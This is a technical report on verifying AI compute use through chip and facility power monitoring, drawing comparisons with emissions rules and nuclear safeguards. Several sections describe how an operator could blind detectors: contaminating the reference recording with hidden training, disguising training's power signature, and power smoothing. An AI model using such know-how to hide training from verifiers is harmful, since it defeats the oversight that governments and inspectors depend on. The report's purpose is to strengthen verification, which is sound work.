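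A small change to that mistake made the monitor fail without raising any alarms. Kimpson kept the forest fitted to text generation alone but included idling in the recording that set the threshold. Because the forest had not been fitted to idling, it gave the idle windows very high scores. These windows made up half of the threshold recording, so the top 5% of scores all came from idling, and the threshold rose from 0.569 to 0.786. Scores for training no longer reached it. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. This happened without any cheating, and from the outside the monitor appeared to work as well as the working one.

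A dishonest operator can make these comparisons fail without warning by running forbidden training while inspectors make the recording, so that the recording includes that training as normal work. In Kimpson's tests, contaminated recordings lowered the detection of some hidden training from 100% to zero without raising any alarm on declared work.

In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) explain why false alarms and detections tend to fall together. They study a test that flags a new case when very few reference cases score as high. Abnormal cases in the reference usually have high scores, so the test flags fewer new cases, both normal and abnormal. On six image datasets with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, contaminating 5% of the reference lowered the actual false-alarm rate to 0.4% and roughly halved the detection rate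 compared with a clean reference. A verifier that judged its monitor by the number of false alarms would have mistaken this change for an improvement.

Their remedy is a small audit of the reference itself. People check the 50 highest-scoring cases and remove the abnormal ones. On the same images, this brought the detection rate back to about 91% of its level with a clean reference. Deleting the highest-scoring cases without checking them was worse, because it also removed unusual but legitimate ones, and false alarms rose to 3.6%. Inspectors could likewise check the highest-scoring stretches of a recording. However, the theory assumes that nobody chose the contamination to defeat the test, so the audit protects better against accidental contamination than against an operator who contaminates the recording on purpose.

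### Supervising the recording and testing the monitor

The verifier has to prevent contamination while making the recording, because it can't detect it afterwards by watching for alarms. Kimpson's first recommendation is that inspectors witness the session and make sure the operator cannot train during it. His own recordings avoided the problem only because he ran all the jobs himself. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how much access inspectors would need to be confident that the code they have read is the code running. Re-running a sample of the requests would confirm that the chip did the declared work, but it would not rule out other work alongside it.

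Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem when they compare each warhead with a template, a warhead they already accept as genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that every measurement depends on the template being authentic. It suggests that inspectors arrive unannounced at a random launch site and pick a random warhead from a missile on active duty as the template. A country is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relies on. This method is less convincing for AI chips, because a randomly chosen chip in everyday service might be running hidden training. Random selection would make it harder to prepare a special chip for the inspectors, but inspectors would still have to check what the chosen chip was running.

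After installing the monitor, the verifier should test it with positive controls, which are jobs the verifier knows to be training. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training. The one blinded by the idle recording flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed it. Contamination can be harder to catch. One contaminated monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed a disguised run completely. Kimpson therefore advises using controls that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work the verifier is worried about would. This brings back some of the need for examples of forbidden work, but only for testing.

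He also recommends testing with declared work that was not used to make the reference, to check whether anything is missing from the recording. Each audit of a facility could include both kinds of test, and a change in results from the previous audit would be a sign that the monitor had drifted.

### The alarm load at 10,000 chips

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If 10,000 chips at an honest facility each had their own probe and raised alarms at the same rate, the verifier would receive about 1,140 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) describes it as a well-known problem that the false-alarm rate of the whole system can be high even when the rate for each stream is low.

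A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. If alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For a single observed event, McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives exact 95% limits of 0.0253 and 5.57 expected events. Dividing these limits by 8.8 hours and multiplying by 10,000 chips gives a range of 29 to 6,300 alarms an hour.

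Even that range is based mostly on idle chips. The monitor ran during 8.35 hours of idling, when the one alarm occurred, and only 28 minutes of text generation. No alarms occurred in those 28 minutes, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate during text generation could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. Across 10,000 chips generating text, that would be 63,000 alarms an hour. The test day included no prompt reading.

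Much longer tests are therefore necessary. By the same Poisson reasoning, to be 95% confident that false alarms are at least a given interval apart on average, a verifier must test for about three times that interval without an alarm. A verifier that can tolerate one false alarm a day across the 10,000 chips, or one per 240,000 chip-hours, would need 720,000 chip-hours without an alarm. That would take 82 years on one chip but three days on all 10,000, so in practice the verifier could confirm the false-alarm rate only after installing the probes.

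The length of the reference recording also limits how low the false-flag rate can be. In the test that Bashari and colleagues study, the rate cannot be set below 1/(n + 1) with a reference of n windows. For the 340 windows used to set Kimpson's threshold, that minimum is about 0.3%. At that rate, 10,000 chips that each start a new window every second would produce about 106,000 false flags an hour, before any rule combines them into alarms. To lower the rate to one in 100,000, inspectors would need almost 140 hours of recordings.

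The verifier can reduce its caseload by waiting longer before it reacts. It has little need for a three-second response if the training run it fears lasts for weeks. If it investigates a chip only after two alarms within the same clock hour, the 1,140 cases an hour drop to about 60, at Kimpson's rate and assuming alarms are independent. Requiring three alarms reduces them to about two. But a chip with one false alarm may be more likely to have another, for instance because new software has changed its signature, and then the reduction would be smaller. The verifier would also miss brief hidden jobs.

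The verifier could also pool alarms across chips, because large training runs use many chips at once. A group of 1,000 chips would average 114 false alarms an hour at Kimpson's rate, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the verifier acted only when a group exceeded 156 alarms in an hour, false alarms alone would prompt action about once every two months across all ten groups. If 100 chips in a group started hidden training and each raised an alarm, the group's total would be around 200, well over the limit. With ten such chips, it would be about 123, well within the normal range. The verifier would also have to know the ordinary alarm rate fairly precisely, and a software update that affected every chip could push all ten groups over the limit at once.

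*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) compares the general tasks of detecting that some stream has changed and identifying which streams have. Combining moderate evidence from many streams can raise an overall alarm sooner, but identifying the changed streams can take more evidence. One of the paper's procedures lowers the evidence required for each stream when several show signs of change. A verifier may only need to know that something is wrong in one hall, since inspectors can work out which chips are involved when they get there.

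A cheaper way to pool would be to put one probe or meter on the power supply of several chips. Kimpson did not test this, and the reading would mix the chips' signals.

If too many alarms remain, inspectors can investigate a random sample to estimate what share are real, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. At 1,140 an hour, the verifier would receive about 190,000 alarms a week. If inspectors examined ten of them and found an innocent cause each time, up to 26% of the rest could still be real, at 95% confidence.

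## Evidence from whole data centres and deployed AI services

A verifier could put one meter on a rack, a hall or a whole site instead of a probe on every chip. This would produce far fewer alarms to investigate, but each reading would combine many jobs with everything else that uses electricity there. Measurements from working sites show how much these other loads add and how ordinary engineering changes the signal before it reaches the meter.

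### What a site meter adds together

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and a power budget of 150 megawatts. Each chip can draw up to 1,020 watts, so together they draw at most 85 megawatts, or 56% of the budget. The rest covers ordinary processors, storage, network equipment, cooling and power-conversion losses. The network linking the chips takes 8–9% by itself.

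Cooling depends on the weather as well as on the computing. Meta sets aside 300 kilowatts for cooling and other mechanical systems on each 3-megawatt switchboard, but summer demand can briefly exceed the planning estimate. A verifier that measured the overhead, P₀, in winter would mistake some of the summer cooling for computing. It could avoid this by metering the cooling equipment separately.

Small errors in the overhead matter at a site this large. One percent of 150 megawatts is 1.5 megawatts, which could power 10^25 FLOP in about 108 days at 1.4 picojoules per operation, the invented figure from the first worked example.

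Meta also had to calibrate its own instruments. The power supply in each rack reports its power draw, but Ardestani and colleagues found that these readings were consistently too high by comparing them with an oscilloscope and with sensors on the panels that feed several racks. Meta now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which comes closest to the panel sensors. This correction could also drift, because the best percentile may depend on how much a job's power fluctuates within a minute.

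Routine tuning at the site also changes how much energy each operation uses. Meta first limited each chip to 960 watts and later raised the limit by 6%, to 1,020 watts, which increased performance by 2–3%. If the chips draw power up to the limit, each operation now uses 3–4% more energy. A program also lowers the limits automatically when a switchboard gets close to its maximum, so the energy used per operation can change from minute to minute.

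New chips have a much larger effect. According to Ardestani and colleagues, Nvidia's GB200 delivers twice the performance per watt of its earlier H100. A verifier that kept using the H100's calibration for the GB200 would miss about half of the computing.

### Power smoothing

Thousands of chips in a large training run pause at the same moment to exchange data, which makes the whole site's power draw swing. *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of an H100, whose draw can fall by 80% within milliseconds. Such swings can destabilise the electricity grid, so operators have a legitimate reason to remove them. As early as 2023, Microsoft researchers published POLCA, a study of power management for language models.

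*EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply with a battery that spreads these changes over thirty seconds or more. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) reviews other methods, including capacitors inside servers and Nvidia firmware that controls how fast a chip's power rises and falls. Meta uses software that runs filler calculations on the chips to keep their power steady. In a training run across a whole site, this removed the pulses completely and reduced performance by less than 3%.

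Smoothing therefore weakens the pattern that a verifier would use to recognise training. If a battery does the smoothing, the verifier can avoid its effect by putting the meter between the battery and the chips, but this doesn't work if software does the smoothing. Filler calculations also use energy, so an estimate of FLOP based on energy would include operations that don't contribute to any model.

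### Detecting a training run in facility power

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a detector that searches for the roughly once-a-second cycle of a large training run. They tested it on a simulated facility where one main job takes 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector gets five minutes of readings, taken 20 times a second, and has to determine whether the main job is training or inference.

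The detector cuts the five minutes into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly power varies at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a strong signal that continues from one piece to the next. The signal's frequency can change, because a real training run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks become congested, but each jump in frequency lowers the score. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports training. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the simulated inference records would exceed it.

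The detector found every training run when the standard deviation of the cycle's frequency was at most 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of runs at the largest variation tested. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a perfectly steady frequency, but only 59% when the standard deviation was 0.1 cycles a second. A 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at each meter. Combining the windows over time reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days of inference.

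Kimpson and colleagues also varied the main training run's share of the power from 20% to 90%, and the detector flagged every run. But the rest of the load was other training and fine-tuning, whose cycles may have helped to trigger the detector. The result therefore doesn't show that it would detect training at a facility with 20% training and 80% inference. In a separate test, all three classifiers still recognised a training run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work.

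Deliberately disguising training lowered detection to as little as 27% of five-minute windows and 87% of day-long runs, but reportedly required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

These rates are only as good as the simulation, which combines published measurements with assumptions.

| Part of the study | Basis |
|---|---|
| Training cycle: about one a second, with a 30% drop in power during communication | Published measurements, through an earlier model by Ko and Zhu (2025) |
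| Power used by inference | The study's own model, not compared with real recordings |
| Path from the chips to the meter | An assumption that the signal arrives unchanged |
| Noise in the meter | An illustrative value |
| Extra computing needed for disguise | Measured while training a small model on one A100 |

The least certain parts are the inference model and the path to the meter. If real inference is more regular than the model assumes, the false-alarm rate will be higher. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that some honest inference might have a training-like cycle, such as servers that only process prompts or a large batch of offline requests. When they tested five periodic loads that were not training, all three classifiers labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training.

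A real verifier would need to set the threshold from recordings of the facility it monitors, made while no training is running. In *Seeing is believing*, Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical for cloud companies to keep a healthy baseline for every setup because their systems are so diverse. Their tool looks for inefficient jobs without such baselines, using only readings the cloud company can see from outside the customer's software. A verifier that needs a recording of each facility could have the same problem.

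Data from Meta's site support the premise that a large training run causes pulses in a whole site's power use. They also cast doubt on the assumption that these pulses reach the meter, because Meta's smoothing removes them. The pulses can also be too slow for the detector to find. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows measurements from a chip with a cycle of about 20 seconds, far slower than the range the detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search for slower cycles by analysing longer pieces of the record.

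Existing meters at a data centre may be too slow for this method. The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection to 32%, and taking only one reading a second reduced it to 33%. Meta's rack power supplies average over one second, and Meta logs a value only every few seconds. That is enough for managing electricity, but a verifier looking for a one-second cycle would have to install its own meter.

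### How much undeclared work a power record can exclude

A detector that recognises training doesn't measure how much computing took place. For that, the verifier can use the bounds on undeclared work that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for the A100. These are expressed as multiples of the chip's capacity in the declared number format. The table shows how the bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more.

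| What the verifier knows or assumes, added step by step | Upper bound on undeclared work |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as two tested parts of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in active use throughout | 0.059 |

The first bound is a worst case that a real chip may never reach, but in tests, undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity was consistent with the power record. The true limit for a verifier that knows only the energy and the number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

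Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed during the original job. Without that, the bound stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use, but they suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the measurements on three more A100s, and the energy use agreed to within 2–3%. This is encouraging for Enskat and Wiesner's plan to calibrate once per chip model, which depends on such agreement but had not been tested for it. Four chips on one cluster are still a small sample, and Kimpson and colleagues expect larger differences between generations of chips, firmware and cooling systems.

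Multiplying these bounds by the number of chips does not give a bound for a whole facility, because the operator chooses how to divide the declared work among the chips and each chip's bound depends on how busy it is. Kimpson and colleagues leave the whole-facility calculation open. They expect a meter on the power feed to give wider bounds because its reading includes cooling and conversion losses. Even on one chip, uncertainty about the overhead accounts for about 70% of the final 0.059.

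### From energy to tokens and prompts

A verifier that wants to know how widely people use an operator's models might try to estimate the number of tokens or prompts from energy use. The energy per token or prompt varies with the model, the hardware and the kind of request. When a chip generates an answer, it has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, and it sits waiting for them. A chip that handles several requests in one batch can use each reading for all of them, so each token takes less energy.

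The size of this saving depends on the requests. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that increasing the batch from 32 to 256 requests cut the energy per token of a 70-billion-parameter model by about 25%. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller model with very short answers. Compared with single requests, batches of 16 cut energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when each request had about 500 tokens of context, but by a factor of only 1.17 with about 4,000 tokens.

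Model size has a more regular effect. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that energy rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters. But a verifier that knows the model still needs to know how long the prompts and answers are. In *TokenPowerBench*, the energy per token of a 70-billion-parameter model roughly tripled when prompts grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

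Answer length can matter even more. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran 16 requests at once on an H200, each with about 4,000 tokens of context. With 10-token answers, the batch used 1,190 joules, or 7.46 per output token. With 512-token answers, it used 5,930 joules, or 0.72 per output token. These totals imply that each extra token per answer added about 9.4 joules for the whole batch. Reading the prompts and starting to write used a fixed amount of about 1,100 joules, which longer answers spread over more tokens.

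If a verifier calibrated on the long answers and users switched to short ones, it would overestimate the number of output tokens about tenfold.

The FLOP estimate would be wrong too. By the rule of two FLOP per parameter per token, the 512-token answers needed only about 12% more computing than the 10-token ones, because most of the tokens were in the prompts. Energy use rose fivefold, so each operation used more than four times as much energy. This difference is larger than the factor of 2.5 between training and inference in the earlier mix example, even though it arose within inference, on the same chip and with the same model.

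*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* calls the energy for reading prompts negligible, but it tested 256-token answers and prompts of at most 2,048 tokens. With the 4,000-token prompts and 10-token answers above, the fixed energy use was about 92% of the total. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) therefore measures energy directly under heavy load instead of giving each model a single energy figure per token.

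### The fall in energy per prompt at Google

Google measured the energy used by the machines behind its public Gemini assistant and divided it by the number of prompts (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. AI chips accounted for 58% of this, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle reserve machines and data-centre overhead. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

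The energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines. If the energy fell at a steady rate, it fell by just under 1% a day. A verifier's fixed factor for energy per prompt would then be 10% too high after about ten days, and about three times the true value after 17 weeks, the audit interval in the earlier drift example.

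The median energy per prompt probably fell in steps. Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt and uses the average for the model that serves the middle prompt as the median. If a model that uses less energy starts serving that prompt, the median drops suddenly. In that case, the verifier would do better to recalibrate whenever the operator changes its models than to repeat the audit every ten days.

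A 33-fold fall in energy per prompt also doesn't mean that energy per operation fell by the same amount. A new model may answer a prompt with far fewer operations, which would not affect a calibration that converts energy into FLOP. Google also uses narrower number formats and keeps its machines busier, and both change the energy per operation. The published breakdown does not separate all of these effects.

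To convert total energy into a number of prompts, the verifier also needs the average energy per prompt, or a separate estimate for each model, because the median would give the wrong count. Suppose 90% of prompts use 0.24 watt-hours and 10% use 5 (the second figure is invented). The median is 0.24 but the average is about 0.72, so dividing total energy by the median would give about three times the true number of prompts. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and that share varies over time.

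Estimates of energy per prompt also differ because researchers count different things. Elsworth and colleagues found that published results for one 70-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from about 580 to 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. A verifier measuring deployment would therefore do better to audit the operator's request logs and use energy only as a rough check on them. Their paper gives Google's energy per prompt but not its number of prompts, so outsiders can't use it to test that method.

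### Training jobs that contain inference

The mix of activities can change within a single job. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, other software scores them, and the training program changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers counts as inference under the definition used so far, but it is done to build a model.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed each stage of reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter model, using a week of request sizes from a Microsoft cloud service. Writing answers took 49% of the time, or 58% when the answers were lengthened to imitate extended reasoning. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts this share at 70–80% for typical jobs. In one of its recordings, chips spent about half of the total time waiting for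 the slowest answers to finish.

If a classifier labels the generation of answers as inference, a facility that does only reinforcement learning could appear to spend just 20–51% of its time on training. The verifier must decide in advance whether all of this work counts towards a training threshold. Inspectors with access to the code could see that the answers are used to train the model, but a power meter could not show this.

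Inference's share is much smaller when measured in operations than in time. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. If the job trains once on every token it generates, inference accounts for about a quarter of the operations but between half and four-fifths of the time. A verifier that used the time shares in the earlier mix formula would give inference far too much weight.

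The stages may also be hard to separate in the power record. Many systems alternate between generating text and training, but *CTRL* (2026) describes a way to run both on the same chips at the same time. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses different clock speeds for the two stages to save energy. This would change the energy used per operation each time the job switched stages, so a single calibration factor for the whole job would depend on how long each stage lasts.

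A facility's power level alone would not reveal changes in its mix of training and inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes the two as needing comparable power, though in different patterns. The Meta and Google papers do not report the mix either. Meta's cluster can run both kinds of work, but Ardestani and colleagues focus on the initial training of large models, and Elsworth and colleagues leave training to future work.

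Independent researchers have little facility data. *LLM-PowerTrace* describes the data on AI power use over time as limited, and Kimpson and colleagues note that facility-scale measurements are proprietary. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* recorded the power use of H100 servers ten times a second but used a model to estimate whole-facility power. To test a calibration, researchers would need a site's meter readings, operation counts and activity mix for the same weeks.

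Operators already hold some of these records. Google links each machine's energy use to the job it runs and the model it serves, and Meta's power-management software reads the size of each job from the scheduler. With access to these records, inspectors could calculate the share of chip time that each kind of work takes. They would still have to check a sample of jobs to confirm that the labels were correct, and count operations to convert shares of chip time into shares of computation.

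## How emissions monitoring and nuclear safeguards schedule their checks

Published data from AI data centres cover too short a period to show how well a calibration lasts over years of routine use. Regulators of power plants and nuclear material have decades of experience with continuous instruments, and they set rules for how often someone must check those instruments.

### Three checks on a power-plant monitor

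US power plants report their pollution under Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the first version in January 1993 for its acid rain programme, and later emissions trading programmes adopted it. Plants in these programmes need an allowance for every ton they emit, so a monitor that reads low saves its owner money. According to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), most plants use continuous monitors, which measure gases such as sulphur dioxide in the smokestack.

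J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023), a compliance publisher's copy of the testing rules, describes three main checks. One is a daily test in which the plant feeds each gas monitor a gas of known concentration. If a sulphur dioxide monitor is off by more than 5% of its span (roughly the top of its measuring range), its data are invalid until it passes a new test. A pass keeps the monitor's data valid for the next 26 hours. Another, the linearity check, repeats the test at low, middle and high concentrations once in every quarter in which the unit runs for at least 168 hours. The equivalent for a data centre's power meter would be a test at idle, half and full load.

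Testing the instrument with gases of known concentration can't show whether it measures the stack gas correctly. To check that, testers run a relative accuracy test audit, measuring the stack gas at least nine times with a separate reference method and comparing the results with the monitor's readings. Relative accuracy is the size of the average difference plus a margin of error, divided by the average reference measurement, so a lower figure is better. The usual limit is 10%.

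Plants normally repeat this audit every two operating quarters. A result of 7.5% or better extends the interval to four, which halves the number of audits. However, the rules let a plant repeat the audit as often as needed to get that result. A monitor with a 30% chance of scoring 7.5% or better on each attempt has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. A verifier of AI computing that rewarded good results with longer intervals would have to limit the number of attempts or take all of them into account.

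The plant may also adjust the monitor shortly before the audit, so that the result does not show how far it had drifted. The interval formula for gradual drift uses that drift, so a verifier should take readings before anyone adjusts the meter. If a monitor fails the audit, its data normally become invalid only from the hour of that audit. Data from earlier months remain valid, although the fault may have started then.

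Between audits, plants run a cheaper comparison. Each quarter, the owner divides the flow of stack gas by the unit's output and compares this ratio with its value at the last audit. For units of at least 60 megawatts, the average difference may be up to 10% if the flow data include a bias correction and 15% if they don't. If the difference exceeds the limit, the owner must re-examine the data, look for a fault or carry out a new audit. Changes in fuel can affect this comparison, just as changes in the mix of work can affect the test on the ratio of metered energy to declared computing. The owner may therefore leave out hours when the unit burned a different type of fuel. Fuel use is easy to document, but an AI operator with the same option could label any inconvenient hour as a different kind of work.

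Passing a cheap test can postpone an expensive one for years. According to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), owners must test the accuracy of fuel flowmeters once every four quarters, but they can delay this test for up to 20 quarters by passing a similar ratio test each quarter.

### A worked bias correction

Suppose testers make nine measurements of sulphur dioxide. The reference method averages 200 parts per million and the monitor averages 190 (invented numbers). The differences average 10 and have a standard deviation of 6. For nine runs, the margin of error is

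2.306 × 6/√9 = 4.6

Relative accuracy is (10 + 4.6)/200, or 7.3%, so the monitor passes and earns the longer interval. But the average difference of 10 exceeds the margin of error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The plant must multiply its later readings by a bias adjustment factor:

1 + 10/190 = 1.053

A later reading of 190 then becomes 200. If the monitor had instead read 10 parts per million too high, the factor would be 1.000 and the plant would over-report by 5% until it fixed the instrument. The rule protects only against under-reporting. A verifier that wants an accurate total would correct errors in both directions, as the difference estimator does.

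The nine measurements also come from a single visit instead of randomly chosen weeks. At 21 minutes each, they would cover just over three hours, and the plant would apply the resulting factor for six months or a year. The factor works only if the bias stays much the same between visits.

### Filling gaps with unfavourable values

If gaps in a monitor's record counted as zero, an owner might profit from a breakdown. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the current official text, instead requires gaps to be filled with values that rise as the monitor becomes less reliable. The last column applies the sulphur dioxide rules to a 30-hour gap at an invented plant. The concentration averages 200 parts per million in the hours on either side of the gap. Over the previous 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 240, the 95th was 260 and the maximum was 300. The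 highest concentration the plant could produce is 500.

| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap | 30-hour gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher | 240 |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 260 |
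| 80% to 90% | Maximum of the previous 720 hours | The same | 300 |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | The same | 500 |

A plant that burns several fuels may keep a separate history for each. If it burns two at once, it either keeps those hours separate or counts them under the fuel with the higher emissions.

An AI verifier could likewise count every missing hour as if all chips had run at full speed. This would give an AI operator less incentive to avoid gaps than a power plant has, because the plant pays for each extra ton while the AI operator loses nothing until its total approaches a threshold. At the data centre from the first worked example, one missing day would add about 4% of the EU threshold to the total. If the verifier suspects hidden work, filling a gap with the average of the hours on either side would be too lenient, because the work may have taken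 place during the gap.

### Predictive emissions monitoring

The monitors described so far measure pollution directly, so their test schedules provide evidence about ageing instruments but little evidence about drift in the relation between a proxy and the quantity it stands for. Predictive emissions monitoring is closer to AI compute monitoring because it estimates pollution from operating data, such as fuel flow and temperature, using a model that the owner has calibrated against measurements in the smokestack.

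EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017) sets the general requirements for predictive emissions monitoring systems. Before a plant uses one to show continual compliance with a limit, testers compare its predictions with reference-method measurements in nine runs at each of three operating levels. The predictions and measurements must have a correlation of at least 0.8. Relative accuracy must be 10% or better at each level, or 20% at lower concentrations. The owner must also define an operating envelope, which is the range of each input that the calibration covers. Predictions based on inputs outside the envelope don't count as valid data.

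A verifier could define a similar envelope for an AI calibration by listing the permitted chip models, number formats, batch sizes and power limits. This envelope would be harder to enforce than a power plant's, because the plant's own sensors show when an input leaves the envelope, but a power meter cannot show that a chip has changed number format.

After certification, the plant must check the model's sensors every day. Each quarter it audits the model by comparing its predictions with at least three half-hour measurements from a portable analyser or the reference method, and once a year a nine-run audit replaces the quarterly one. If the system passes a full year of quarterly audits and the next annual one, a single mid-year audit can replace the quarterly ones until the system fails an audit.

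Some of these intervals rest on judgement and experience. EPA's *Request for Changes to the PEMS Approval* (2025), a letter about eight gas turbines at a Texas power plant, explains that the agency originally required monthly audits of predictive emissions monitoring systems as a compromise between the daily and quarterly tests for conventional monitors. The agency has now reduced the turbines' audits to one a quarter because plants with approved predictive systems almost always passed. It also requires the owner to submit the detailed measurements so that officials can check the reported passes.

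A record of passed audits is useful evidence only if it is long. If one system passes 12 monthly audits in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. If eight similar systems pass all 96 of their combined audits, the upper limit falls to about 3%. AI facilities could pool their evidence like this if they ran similar chips and software, but a major software update might make the earlier passes irrelevant.

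### New fuels and new operating conditions

In addition to scheduled checks, the rules for predictive systems require the owner to recertify the system after a failed audit or a change that could significantly affect emissions, such as turbine ageing, a modified process or new pollution controls. A system certified for a unit running at 80–100% of its range needs new tests before the owner can rely on it at 50–100%. If the fuel affects the predictions, testers must determine the accuracy for each fuel unless the model's calibration already covered those fuels. The owner has 60 operating days or 180 calendar days to complete recertification, whichever ends sooner.

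Part 75 lets owners of gas- and oil-fired units that run only occasionally use an even simpler proxy, estimating nitrogen oxides from the rate at which the unit draws heat from its fuel. Testers measure emissions at four loads for each fuel and draw a curve through the results. EPA requires a new curve every five years, or sooner if other operating conditions stay outside the tested range for more than 16 consecutive operating hours. For each hour outside the range, the owner must report a substitute value.

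These curves correspond to the separate energy factors for training and inference in the earlier comparison of remedies. When a unit burns two fuels at once, the owner meters each fuel, reads its emission rate from its own curve and averages the rates, weighted by the heat each fuel supplies. A fuel mixture can have its own curve if its composition varies by no more than 10%. A data centre with a single power meter has no equivalent way to measure training and inference separately.

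Owners of very small emitting units can avoid continuous monitoring. They estimate emissions using a standard rate for each fuel, and may assume that the unit burned fuel at its maximum rate in every hour it ran. Small data centres could similarly use worst-case bounds instead of continuous monitoring.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards deal more directly with operators that might cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. At a plant that processes powders or liquids, inspectors can't simply count items, so the IAEA relies on a material balance over a set period:

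unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The agency calls this difference "material unaccounted for". Suppose a fuel plant starts with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000, ships 990 and finds 204 at the end. The unexplained difference is 6 kilograms. This doesn't necessarily mean theft, because each of the four figures contains measurement error. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary gives an expected standard error of 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication. For 1,000 kilograms, that is 5 kilograms, so a difference of 6 is unremarkable.

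The same error limits what the balance can detect. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. If the verifier accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 8.2 kilograms, and a loss of 8 kilograms would trigger it only 48% of the time. Detecting that loss 95% of the time would require a standard error of 2.4 kilograms. The problem is worse at larger plants, because the glossary's error figure for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, which at a plant handling 8 tonnes a year is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

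Honest operators can also have large discrepancies. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up as residue in the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant.

Inspectors check the operator's declarations by measuring a random sample of items and scaling the average difference between the measured and declared values up to the whole stock. This is the difference estimator, with the declarations as the proxy.

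Between visits, the IAEA uses unattended instruments, including cameras, radiation detectors and electronic seals. It protects them with housings that reveal tampering and with digital signatures on the data. As long as a container's seal and camera record are intact, inspectors don't have to remeasure it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. A gap in the record can force inspectors to establish a new baseline, which may be impossible. After Iran removed monitoring cameras in 2022, the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about the country's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

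### Inspection intervals based on the time to misuse

The IAEA sets inspection frequency mainly by how quickly a country could turn the material into weapon components, which it calls the conversion time. To be timely, it must detect a diversion before that work could be finished, or soon afterwards. The glossary gives these estimates and goals:

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
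|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals are defaults, and the IAEA has relaxed some of them, including the one for spent fuel, in countries where broader inspections have made it confident that there are no undeclared nuclear activities. The emissions rules similarly allow longer intervals between checks when the evidence is good.

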